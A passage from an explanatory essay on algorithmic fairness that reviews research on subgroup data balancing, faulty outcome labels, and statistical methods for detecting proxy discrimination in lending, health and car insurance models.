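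Alloula and colleagues changed how many men and women were in the training data, but not how often each had the condition the model was trained to detect. That probably explains most of the disagreement. The balancing Idrissi and colleagues used breaks a misleading link between a group and an outcome, while adding members of a group can leave the link in place. Their method would even work on the invented city, where the lender's model gave northerners lower scores. Keeping 100 people who repaid and 100 who defaulted from each group would make area useless as a predictor. But it would also discard 1,600 of the 2,000 records, and the model would predict a 50% repayment rate for everybody when the true rate is 85%, so the lender would have to correct the predicted rate afterwards.

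Balancing the answers alone, without regard to the trait, was less reliable. Cutting the data so that each answer was equally common lowered average worst-group accuracy to 69.6%. Developers also need group labels to choose between versions of a model. When the researchers picked the version with the best overall accuracy, the group-balanced models lost more than 10 points of worst-group accuracy.

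*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a simple linear classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Such a classifier draws its boundary according to the most extreme cases, and a larger group has more of them.

Developers can also add records instead of swapping them. Rolf and colleagues note that after *Gender Shades* exposed errors in commercial face software, companies collected more data on the affected groups and often improved overall accuracy too. Hospitals may find this harder because the extra records usually come from elsewhere. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one American hospital and then added 1,000 from another, using 12 hospitals in all. Increases in a group's share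 of the data had no statistically significant relationship with the model's accuracy for that group, and the number of added records predicted accuracy no better. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for Black and white patients, but almost every addition reduced it for the group recorded as "other".

The gap between how often a model predicted an outcome for a group and how often it occurred did track accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 20% of a group in which 10% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Still, the gap is an easy way to check whether a new data source suits a group. Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's scores so that, for instance, 20% of the people with a score of 20% have the outcome. Calibration raised the gain for "other" patients from 6.1 to 8.7 points when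 combined with the best choice of extra data, but increased their loss from 3.4 to 13 points when combined with the worst.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

All these experiments treat the labels, the answers a model learns from, as correct. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need shows what happens when they are not. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Equal access for equally ill patients would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

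The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. More records of Black patients would only have helped the model learn this difference more precisely, and testing its accuracy on cost would not have revealed a problem.

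Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at finding high-cost patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of need, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of them. But blood pressure and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

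The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors could overrule the original algorithm, but they had done much less to reduce the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

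Records of past decisions can be faulty labels too. Police data depend on where officers looked for crime as well as where it happened, and supervisors' ratings of employees may reflect prejudice. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply to a firm are qualified, but managers have hired 80% of the qualified men, 60% of the qualified women, and nobody else. If its inputs reveal sex, a model trained on these decisions will predict a 40% chance of being hired for a man and 30% for a woman. Its predictions would be the same with ten times as many records, or with equal numbers of men and women.

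### How to decide what to fix

A developer who finds that a model works worse for one group should check the label first, because the other checks all depend on it. To do this, the developer can take people with the same score and compare the groups on an independent measure of what matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests. If the groups differ, the developer needs to find a better label before collecting more data.

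If the label holds up, the method in Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, helps to separate the remaining causes. They split each group's error into variance, which comes from having too few records, bias, which comes from a model too simple to fit the group, and noise, which the available features can't explain. ("Bias" here is the statistician's term and has nothing to do with prejudice.)

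Variance is the easiest to check. The developer trains the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 records, for example, and plots the error for each group. If the disadvantaged group's error is still falling at the largest size, more data should help. Chen and colleagues did this with census data on income. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The developer can also hold the total fixed and vary the disadvantaged group's share to find out whether the extra records should come from that group. Measuring separation first may show that this second test isn't worth running.

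If the curve has flattened, the developer should try a more flexible model. If that helps the disadvantaged group, the old model was too simple. If several different models stop at about the same error, the features are probably inadequate, and the developer should look for the subgroup with the widest gap. In the census data, this subgroup was managers and executives. Among them, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help.

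The lender with 3,800 records from group A and 200 from group B has this last problem. Even with equal numbers of records from each group, its model would give everyone the same score, and no model can do better when the only feature is whether someone has borrowed before. The lender needs another feature that explains why the same history means different things in the two groups. Using group membership would improve the predictions but also expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

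## Testing whether a feature reveals group membership

An organisation that follows the White House Blueprint's advice on proxies has to find out whether a feature could reveal group membership, and then whether its model relies on that information. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the world, which anyone can check without seeing a model. It is about proxy capacity, or how well someone could recover race from the feature. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how one model works. It is about proxy use, which, like proxy capacity, is a matter of degree.

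A feature can reveal group membership without a model using that information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs of faces. Modern software could probably work out people's skin colour from them, but a program trained on the photographs does not necessarily treat anyone worse because of it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder case, in which the decision does depend on the revealing feature. A city has two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. One of each is a suburb, and a bank lends only in those two. An applicant's postcode reveals race, but living in the suburbs is unrelated to race in this city, so the bank's decision uses none of the postcode's information about race.

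### One feature or several

A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals group membership. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal it together, even if none does so alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys and now admits girls too. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, having gone there is weak evidence of someone's sex, as is being over a certain age. Together they are conclusive, because everyone of that age who went to the school is male. Tschantz makes a similar point about language. For example, speaking Portuguese at home is much better evidence that someone is an immigrant if they live in Norway than if they live in Portugal.

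A feature's capacity to reveal group membership also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to a protected characteristic across the world, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. If a company markets its hiring software everywhere but most of its customers are in Atlanta, a test on worldwide data would miss the problem.

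### Statistical and causal definitions

On a statistical definition, any association between a feature and a protected characteristic gives the feature some capacity to act as a proxy. On a causal definition, how the association arose also matters. Two of the causal graphs that Weerts and colleagues draw show the difference. In the first, an outside factor causes both the protected characteristic and the feature, but neither of these directly causes the other. In the second, the characteristic also directly causes the feature. The feature has statistical capacity in both cases. Under a causal definition by Kilbertus and colleagues, it can be a proxy only in the second, because a proxy must be caused by the protected characteristic, directly or through intermediate steps.

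Counting a feature as a proxy only if it causes group membership, or is caused by it, would exclude some effective proxies. In an example from Tschantz, an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs could favour applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both cheaper to insure and more willing to do the job, so the employer could use willingness to predict medical costs even though neither causes the other.

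The statistical definition, by contrast, is too broad because it includes features that hardly anyone would call proxies. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is testing for the cause of the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call such a test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

### Why the feature is useful

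*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) offers a narrower definition that handles the sickle-cell test well. Under this definition, proxy discrimination occurs only when a feature that disadvantages a protected group is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. The decision-maker may want to exclude the group, as when American lenders refused to serve Black neighbourhoods. The feature may also be useful because group membership itself predicts something legitimate, such as insurance claims, in which case discrimination can occur without anyone intending or even noticing it.

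One of their examples is the website of a support group for people with Huntington's disease. The disease has a single genetic cause, and almost everyone with the faulty gene develops it. If the law stops an insurer from using genetic tests, its model could still set higher prices for people who visit the website. Relatives and carers visit it too, so the visits are an imperfect guide. But they help predict whether a visitor will develop the disease only because they are evidence of the gene, which makes them a proxy for genetic risk under the narrower definition.

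A second example shows how a feature can be a proxy for one characteristic and not for another. A life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the group's members and 1% of other applicants carry a variant, and that 60% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers will make a claim. Then 30% of members will claim, compared with 10.5% of other applicants. But members and non-members with the same carrier status claim equally often. Membership no longer helps predict claims once the insurer knows who carries a variant, so it is a proxy for genetic risk.

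By contrast, membership is not a proxy for race if the same percentages hold within each race. Black members would still claim more often than other Black applicants (30% to 10.5%), so membership would be just as useful for predicting claims if the insurer knew applicants' race. The surcharge could still have a disparate impact on Black applicants, since it probably falls mostly on them.

By this standard, area was a proxy for group membership in the invented city with a north and a south, because people within each group repaid equally often wherever they lived.

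The remedy for such a proxy depends on why the protected characteristic predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer that needs tall workers but has no record of applicants' height, so its model infers sex from what they watch on Netflix. Recording height would make that inference unnecessary. In car insurance, sex predicts claims partly through how carefully young people drive. Careful driving is harder to measure than height, though devices that record sudden stops are beginning to help. No such substitute exists for the Huntington's gene, which causes the disease directly. If an insurer gives its model more data but not the gene, the model will only find better proxies.

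The narrower definition is hard to apply as a routine screen. The auditor needs data on outcomes as well as on features and group membership, and a feature can be a proxy in one model but not in another that predicts something else. Often a feature is useful for several reasons. Proxy capacity is easier to measure because it doesn't require outcome data.

### Correlation and mutual information

The simplest test of whether a feature reveals group membership is correlation. An auditor calculates the correlation between the feature and a record of who belongs to the group. The result is a number between −1 and 1, where zero means no straight-line relationship. The test takes so little computation that an auditor can run it on thousands of features, but it can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. For example, if most members of a group have middling incomes and few are rich or poor,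 the correlation between income and membership could be close to zero.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about group membership, whatever the shape of the relationship. It also works for categories with no natural order, such as occupations. Weerts and colleagues calculated it for the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On a scale where 1 means that two variables are interchangeable, the feature with the highest score for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, at 0.271. For race, it was country of birth, at 0.094.

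Some categories reveal group membership almost perfectly, even though neither score looks alarming. Among the relationship categories, the researchers found that 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. Other categories, such as "own child" and "not in family", contained many people of both sexes and lowered the average. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, although so few people are weak evidence.

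Any measure averaged over the whole population can understate how much a feature reveals about a few people. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people belong to a group, and that a feature equals 1 for only 50 people, all of them members. The correlation is only about 0.21, and knowing the feature removes less than 4% of the uncertainty about membership. Yet everyone with the value 1 is a member, and a model could single out those 50 people.

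An auditor could look for such cases by testing every value of every feature, and every subgroup within a protected group. But this soon requires so many comparisons that some features will look revealing by chance. An auditor with enough ways to measure an association can also deliberately make almost any feature look like a proxy, which Tschantz calls "proxy fishing".

### Predicting the characteristic from all the features

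Testing features one at a time can miss a proxy formed by several features together. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, train a model to predict the protected characteristic from all the other features. They measure its success by the balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups, where zero means perfect prediction. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a model that labels everyone a non-member is right 90% of the time. But it is wrong about every member, so its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing.

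Feldman and colleagues proved that this error rate is connected to the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects 40% of a minority and 50% of the majority, an impact ratio of 0.8. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. This guess is wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so the balanced error rate is 45%. If the employer selected more of the majority, the ratio would be lower and the guess would be right more often.

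In general, if an employer selects a share β of the minority and the impact ratio is 0.8 or lower, it is possible to predict group membership with a balanced error rate of at most

1/2 − β/8

An auditor can also use this result to rule out such a ratio. If nobody can predict group membership from the features that accurately, no model using those features can select that share of the minority and produce the ratio. In the invented city, the lender approved 20% of group B, so the error rate in predicting membership would have to be above 47.5% to rule it out. Guessing a person's group from their area gives an error rate of 20%, far below that threshold.

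The guarantee depends on how well the test model can predict group membership. A simple model may fail where a more flexible one would succeed, for example if the product of two features reveals membership but neither does alone. Weerts and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use the same type of model for the test as for the real decisions. Feldman and colleagues see an advantage in this because better learning algorithms, which may discriminate in subtler ways, also improve the test.

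The guarantee is also of little use when an employer selects very few people. If it hires 1% of minority applicants, the error-rate threshold is 49.9%. With 1,000 people from each group, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish a worrying result from random guessing. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire.

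Large datasets have the opposite problem, as they almost always fail the test. Datta and colleagues point out that enough features together can be expected to predict any protected characteristic, and that banning all such sets would rule out most machine learning. They therefore count a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the protected characteristic and the characteristic also predicts the feature. At a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room someone uses reveals their sex, and their sex reveals the room. Their locker number also reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the number, so the number is not a proxy in itself. This stricter definition clears the bank that lends in two suburbs. Unfortunately, it also clears the feature that identifies 50 of the 1,000 group members, because only 5% of members have the value 1.

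### Looking for the most revealing value

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for that kind of feature. Sharma works for Upstart, an American online lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their success.

The distributional proxy test starts with one feature, X, and a record of group membership, Z, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If X is a category, such as country of birth, the auditor calculates the share of group members among people with each value. If X is a number, the auditor first divides people into slices, for example the tenth with the lowest incomes, the next tenth and so on. Sharma calls each value or slice a region. The feature fails if the highest share in any region reaches a threshold T:

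max P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T

A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. If half the population belongs to a group, a region in which 95% of people are members has 19 times the usual odds of membership. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, reaching 95% would take about 614 times the usual odds. Sharma instead fixes B, the number by which a region has to multiply the odds (statisticians call it a Bayes factor), and works out T from B and the group's share of the population, π:

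T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

When B is 19, the threshold is 0.37 for a group that makes up 3% of the population, 0.95 for one that makes up half, and 0.99 for one that makes up 80%.

Applied to the two invented examples, the tests give very different results.

| Measure | Feature that equals 1 for 50 of 1,000 members | Area in the city with a north and a south |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.21 | 0.60 |
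| Uncertainty about membership removed | 4% | 28% |
| Balanced error rate | 47.5% | 20% |
| Highest share of group members in any region | 100% | 80% |
| Sharma's threshold with B = 19 | 68% | 95% |

The first feature fails Sharma's test. Area passes because living in the north multiplies the odds of belonging to group B by only four, even though the lender that used area approved 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The averages rank the two features the other way round, and that ranking is right for some purposes. A lender that rejected all 50 people with the value 1 and approved everyone else would still approve 95% of the group, well above the four-fifths line. Sharma's test addresses the risk that a model will single out a few members, which is closer to disparate treatment. A lender that ran only this test, with B set at 19, could miss the kind of postcode effect that people usually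 mean by a proxy.

### How the test performed

Sharma first tried the test on simulated data for 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to a group. In the first feature, the share of members rose smoothly. In the second, members clustered in a pocket in the middle of the range. The third had a rare value that only 1% of people shared. The table shows the averages when the most revealing region had 40 times the usual odds of membership. With B at 19, the threshold was 0.83.

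| Simulated feature | Highest share of members | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

Sharma's measure gave similar values for all three features, while correlation missed the pocket and mutual information almost missed the rare value. However, the simulation favored the test because the pocket exactly filled one of the ten slices into which the test divided people. If the pocket had been split equally between two slices, members would have made up only about half of each, and the feature would have passed. Sharma acknowledges the problem and suggests overlapping slices, but these require many more comparisons.

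On the Adult dataset, the test flagged being a husband as a proxy for being a man, and being a wife or working in domestic service as proxies for being a woman. Of the 242 people in domestic service, 94% were women. The test also flagged nine countries of birth, including China, India and Vietnam, as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Being born in the United States had higher mutual information with this group than being born in any of those countries, although only 1% of US-born people belonged to it.

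Adjusting the threshold to the size of the group has strange consequences. People whose race was recorded as "other" made up 0.8% of the dataset, so their threshold was 13.7%. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for this group, although about 80% of the people born there did not belong to it. For white people, who made up 85.5% of the dataset, the threshold was 99.1% and the test flagged nothing.

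In the second public dataset, a 2018 survey of incomes in California, Sharma set B at 3 and found that education was a proxy for people of "some other race", because they were unusually common among those without a high-school diploma. Allowing for chance, they made up at least 29% of that group, just over the threshold of 28%. With B at 19, the threshold would have been about 72% and education would not have counted as a proxy. Removing education made a model slightly worse at predicting who earned more than $50,000. Sharma also offers a method for adjusting such a feature instead of deleting it.

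Sharma's test covers only simple proxies. Features that pass individually may still reveal group membership in combination, so a lender would also need something like Feldman and colleagues' test. Sharma's test also requires a record of group membership, which lenders often lack. If they estimate membership instead, errors in the estimates tend to hide real proxies, and an estimate based on addresses can't fairly test whether postcode is a proxy.

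### Who sets the threshold

American lenders have screened features for many years without an agreed numerical threshold. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test for discrimination. Most firms begin with a qualitative review, in which people look through the features for protected characteristics and for anything with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then check for features that correlate highly with a protected characteristic. At many firms, the people who build models can't see demographic data, so a separate team does the testing.

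A regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often sort features into red, yellow and green lists. Modellers may not use red features, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. The lists therefore combine two different judgements, since a feature can be red because it reveals too much about race, but is green because it is sensibly related to repayment, regardless of what else it reveals.

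Regulators have not told lenders which thresholds to use. One lawyer complained to Black and colleagues that there were "still no metrics" for disparate impact tests, and Sharma finds that the law doesn't clearly define how strong the link between a feature and a group may be. Sharma leaves the choice of B to each organisation and suggests using two values to sort features into low, medium and high risk. This gives a lender consistent rules but lets it choose how strict to be, so a lender that wanted to keep education in its model could set B at 19 instead of 3.

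Credit scores show how much the test for a proxy depends on judgement. Average scores differ between demographic groups, so they can act as proxies to some degree, yet lenders agree that using them is not disparate treatment. The usual justification is that a score gives some information about how people handle debt, so it should help to predict repayment within each group as well as between groups.

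Whether a feature that reveals group membership counts as a proxy depends on the definition. Under one that Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if group membership accounts for all of its connection with the outcome. A credit score that helps predict repayment among people of the same race is therefore not a proxy, however strongly it correlates with race. Prince and Schwarcz require only that part of the feature's usefulness come from group membership, so the same score could be partly a proxy. They discuss car and home insurers' use of credit information to predict claims, which critics call proxy discrimination by race and income. Prince and Schwarcz consider the charge plausible, but say much of the evidence suggests that credit information predicts claims because it reflects how careful people are.

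Sharma suggests that lenders use accepted features such as credit scores as reference points when they choose B. That would build the industry's past decisions into the threshold. If credit scores reveal quite a lot about group membership, any feature that reveals less would pass, even one with a much weaker connection to repayment. I would rather lenders recorded two separate figures, one for how much a feature reveals about group membership and one for how much it adds to predictions within each group.

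Tschantz doubts that any cut-off could settle which features are proxies, because almost every useful feature is at least a weak proxy for something. Features on the green list still face scrutiny when lenders put their riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, through a separate disparate impact review. That review covers a credit score's effect on approval rates even if nobody regards the score as a proxy.

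## Testing whether a model uses a proxy

Screening a model's inputs shows what the model could learn about group membership, but an auditor usually has to examine the model itself to find out whether it relies on that information. Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program built from smaller calculations, such as a check on whether an applicant lives in certain postcodes. They count a calculation as a proxy if its result is associated with the protected characteristic and influences the model's output.

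Association ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the result and the characteristic reveal each other perfectly. Influence is the share of random swaps that change the decision. In each swap, one person's result is replaced with that of someone chosen at random, and everything else stays the same. In the invented city with a north and a south, the lender's check on where applicants live has an association of 0.16 with group membership. Its influence is 0.5, because half of the swaps exchange one area for the other.

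An auditor who looks only at decisions can miss a proxy. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours white postcodes but hides this by also approving people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably turn it down. Suppose postcode reveals race perfectly, the two groups are the same size, and half of each group is keen to borrow. If the bank approves the keen applicants in white postcodes and the reluctant ones in Black postcodes, it approves half of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0 and the decisions have no association with race. But the postcode check inside the model has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision.

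### Searching through a model's calculations

The search program checks every calculation in a model, from single comparisons to the whole model, and lists those that exceed thresholds for both association and influence. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable.

Datta and colleagues tried this on the Adult census data. They removed sex and trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000. A bank might use such a prediction to approve loans. The tree's first question was about a person's relationship to the head of the household, with categories such as "husband" and "wife". The search flagged this question as strongly associated with sex and highly influential. A companion program, which repairs models by replacing calculations with constants, left the question in place but removed a question about education further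 down the tree, which made the relationship question much less influential.

In data on 125 Japanese credit applicants, the association with sex was 0.005 for the whole decision tree and 0.020 for its first question, about joblessness. A lender could probably defend that question, since people without jobs may struggle to repay.

The researchers also analysed the promotion exam behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. Everyone who qualified for lieutenant was white. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, and its parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. With only 118 candidates, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

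The search needs full access to the model, and the number of calculations to check can grow exponentially. The search can also miss a proxy made of many weak parts scattered through the model. The software handled decision trees and several other common types of model, but not neural networks.

A deeper problem is that the result depends on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues defined proxy use this way because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. Two programs that always make the same decisions can therefore get different results, and a dishonest developer could rewrite a model to hide a proxy.

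### Finding proxies in linear regression

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved the problem of scattered proxies for one type of model. A linear regression multiplies each feature X by a coefficient β and adds up the results. Yeom and colleagues define a component of the model as

α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

where each α is between 0 and 1. A component can thus include all of one feature's contribution, half of another's and none of a third's. Its association is its squared correlation with the protected characteristic, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

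There are infinitely many components, so a program can't check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues represent each feature's contribution as an arrow whose length is the contribution's standard deviation. The angle between two arrows shows how strongly the contributions correlate. They are uncorrelated if the arrows are at right angles and perfectly correlated if the arrows point the same way. Adding contributions means laying their arrows end to end.

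The protected characteristic is also represented by an arrow. Components with a strong enough association with it have arrows that point in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction, so they lie inside a pair of cones around its arrow. The longest arrow in the cones represents the most influential of these components.

Finding the longest arrow directly is hard because a search can get stuck on one that is longer than its neighbours but not the longest overall. The researchers therefore maximise the combined length of the arrows that make up a component. This is never less than the component's own length, just as two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. This turns the task into a second-order cone program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly, and it took less than a second in the researchers' tests. Because the method overestimates influence,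 it can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing above the thresholds, the model has no such proxy.

Some proxies may be lawful because they use a feature that serves a business necessity. An auditor can mark one such feature as exempt. The method then exempts a component if it would not be a proxy without that feature, and if its association with the protected characteristic is not much stronger than the feature's. The second condition prevents a developer from combining the exempt feature with others to make a much stronger proxy.

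### Results on two law enforcement datasets

Yeom and colleagues first examined the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they approximated it with a linear regression trained on records of 290,085 people, which accounted for about 80% of the variation in the scores. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.01, the highest influence was 0.88. It fell to about 0.11 when the minimum association was 0.03, and to below 0.03 when the minimum was 0.05. When they exempted gang membership, the feature most strongly associated with race, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033.

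That is fairly reassuring about proxies in the scores, but an association of 0.05 still corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. The case for the exemption also depends on whether the police record gang membership fairly. If officers are quicker to list Black residents as gang members, exempting the feature leaves in place a proxy that the test correctly detected.

The second model was a hypothetical one that used 90 features from census data to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. The researchers treated the difference between the Black and white shares of the population as the protected characteristic. This difference had an association of 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the predictions.

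One component, which used 58 of the features, had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. No single feature had an association above 0.73, so testing one feature at a time would have understated the problem. Exempting any one feature made little difference because others carried nearly the same information.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions did. The rest of the model cancelled out most of this variation. Researchers disagree about whether such a component should count as a proxy. Tschantz describes a causal definition under which a model doesn't use a feature if the feature's effects on the prediction cancel out. Yeom and colleagues count it because equal averages can hide unfairness to individuals. For example, police could arbitrarily lower some Black residents' scores until the group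 averages matched, which would leave other Black residents with inflated scores.

### Fitting a model with and without group membership

A simpler test compares two regressions. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) developed a framework for models that may not use race, sex or age but do use contentious features such as postcodes and credit scores. An auditor fits one regression without the protected characteristic and another with it. If a feature's coefficient changes, the feature was to some extent acting as a proxy for the characteristic.

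In the invented city, regressions that predict repayment give these results:

| Features in the regression | South compared with north | Group A compared with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 6 points | Not included |
| Area and group | 0 points | 10 points |

The six-point gap between areas falls to zero, as it should for a feature with no effect of its own. The test can also reveal a partial proxy. Suppose instead that living in the south raised repayment by 3 points within each group. The area coefficient would then fall from 9 points to 3, and two-thirds of the apparent effect of area would be due to group membership.

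Huang and Hooker note in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, used the same approach in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores. Colorado has proposed a version of it for life insurers.

To detect this proxy, the auditor needs data on who repaid, so that the regressions can predict repayment rather than the lender's predictions. Those predictions depend only on area. A regression on them would give an area coefficient of 6 points whether or not it included group membership, and the auditor would find no proxy.

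The test also works less well when a feature and the protected characteristic carry almost the same information. Tschantz gives the example of two features that predict an outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which tends to share weight among related features, gives either feature a coefficient of 1 when it is the only one in the model, but 0.5 each when both are included. Whichever feature the auditor starts with will look like a proxy for the other, so the auditor has to know how the two are related in the world. Lasso regression, which tends to pick one of the two and drop the other, can be even less stable.

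### Car insurance prices in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied the coefficient-shift test to 34 car insurers in Illinois, using quotes that ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had published in 2017. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only the insurer and the postcode changed. In 104 of the 923 postcodes, at least half of the residents were not white. The average premium in those postcodes was $482 a year, about 35% higher than the average of $356 elsewhere. The average cost of claims per insured vehicle, which the state's insurance department calculates for each area, was only about 12% higher.

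After controlling for this measure of risk and for whether a postcode was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that every insurer charged more in minority postcodes. At the average premium, the gaps ranged from $34 to $158 a year.

They also showed that auditors often miscalculate how certain such estimates are. A regression fits a straight line to the prices, and the usual standard errors are calculated as if deviations from that line were random noise. But a pricing program is deterministic, so the same driver at the same address always gets the same quote. Prices deviate from the line because the insurer's formula is more complicated than the auditor's. For example, it may add a surcharge in certain territories. If minority postcodes are concentrated there, the deviations are related to the characteristic the auditor is testing.

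The usual standard errors can then be too large or too small. Huang and Hooker used a "sandwich" estimator instead, which allows the deviations to be larger in some kinds of postcode than in others. For the price gap, the resulting standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones.

The correction mattered far more in the test of whether state risk, the claims measure, was a proxy for a postcode's minority status. Both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients tend to be too high or too low together, and the difference between them is much more certain than either coefficient alone. This would be true even if the prices were random. The standard formula treats the coefficients as independent. The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average.

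None of the 34 insurers showed a statistically significant shift with the standard formula, but all 34 did with the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged only the 16 insurers whose coefficient moved by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

These 34 results add less evidence to the price gaps than they seem to. Every insurer quoted for the same postcodes, so the shift in each insurer's coefficient is its price gap, measured in logarithms, multiplied by the same number, about 0.09. Any insurer with a gap therefore has a shift. Whether the shift exceeds 10% also depends on how strongly the insurer's prices respond to state risk. USAA Casualty, with a gap of only $35, had a shift of 11.5%, while State Farm's two companies, with gaps of $92, had shifts of 7.4%. Because the regressions predict prices and not claims, a shift shows that prices are related to a postcode's minority status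 in ways that state risk doesn't explain, but not that insurers use state risk to infer race.

Huang and Hooker present the study as an illustration of their method, not as evidence of discriminatory intent. The data describe areas, and minority status comes from the census, so the results can't show what individual Black or white drivers pay. The quotes cover one type of driver and are not premiums people paid. The risk measure averages claims from 2012 to 2014 across all insurers, and the industry objects that it is a poor measure of any one company's costs.

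The choice of control variables can bias the price gap in either direction. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) addresses this problem. An insurer may look worse than it is if the auditor leaves out a cause of claims, or better if the auditor controls for a feature that is itself a proxy, such as a territorial surcharge with no basis in risk.

### Pass, fail or insufficient information

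An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap, and an insurer fails only if there is strong enough evidence against that assumption. An unfair insurer can therefore pass when there is too little data for a precise estimate, while an insurer with a lot of data can fail because of a gap of a few cents. Equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines work alike, instead assumes that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and the insurer passes only if the data show that it is smaller.

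Huang and Hooker's rule uses a 90% confidence interval, the range of gaps that are reasonably consistent with the data. The insurer passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the auditor doesn't have enough information and should collect more.

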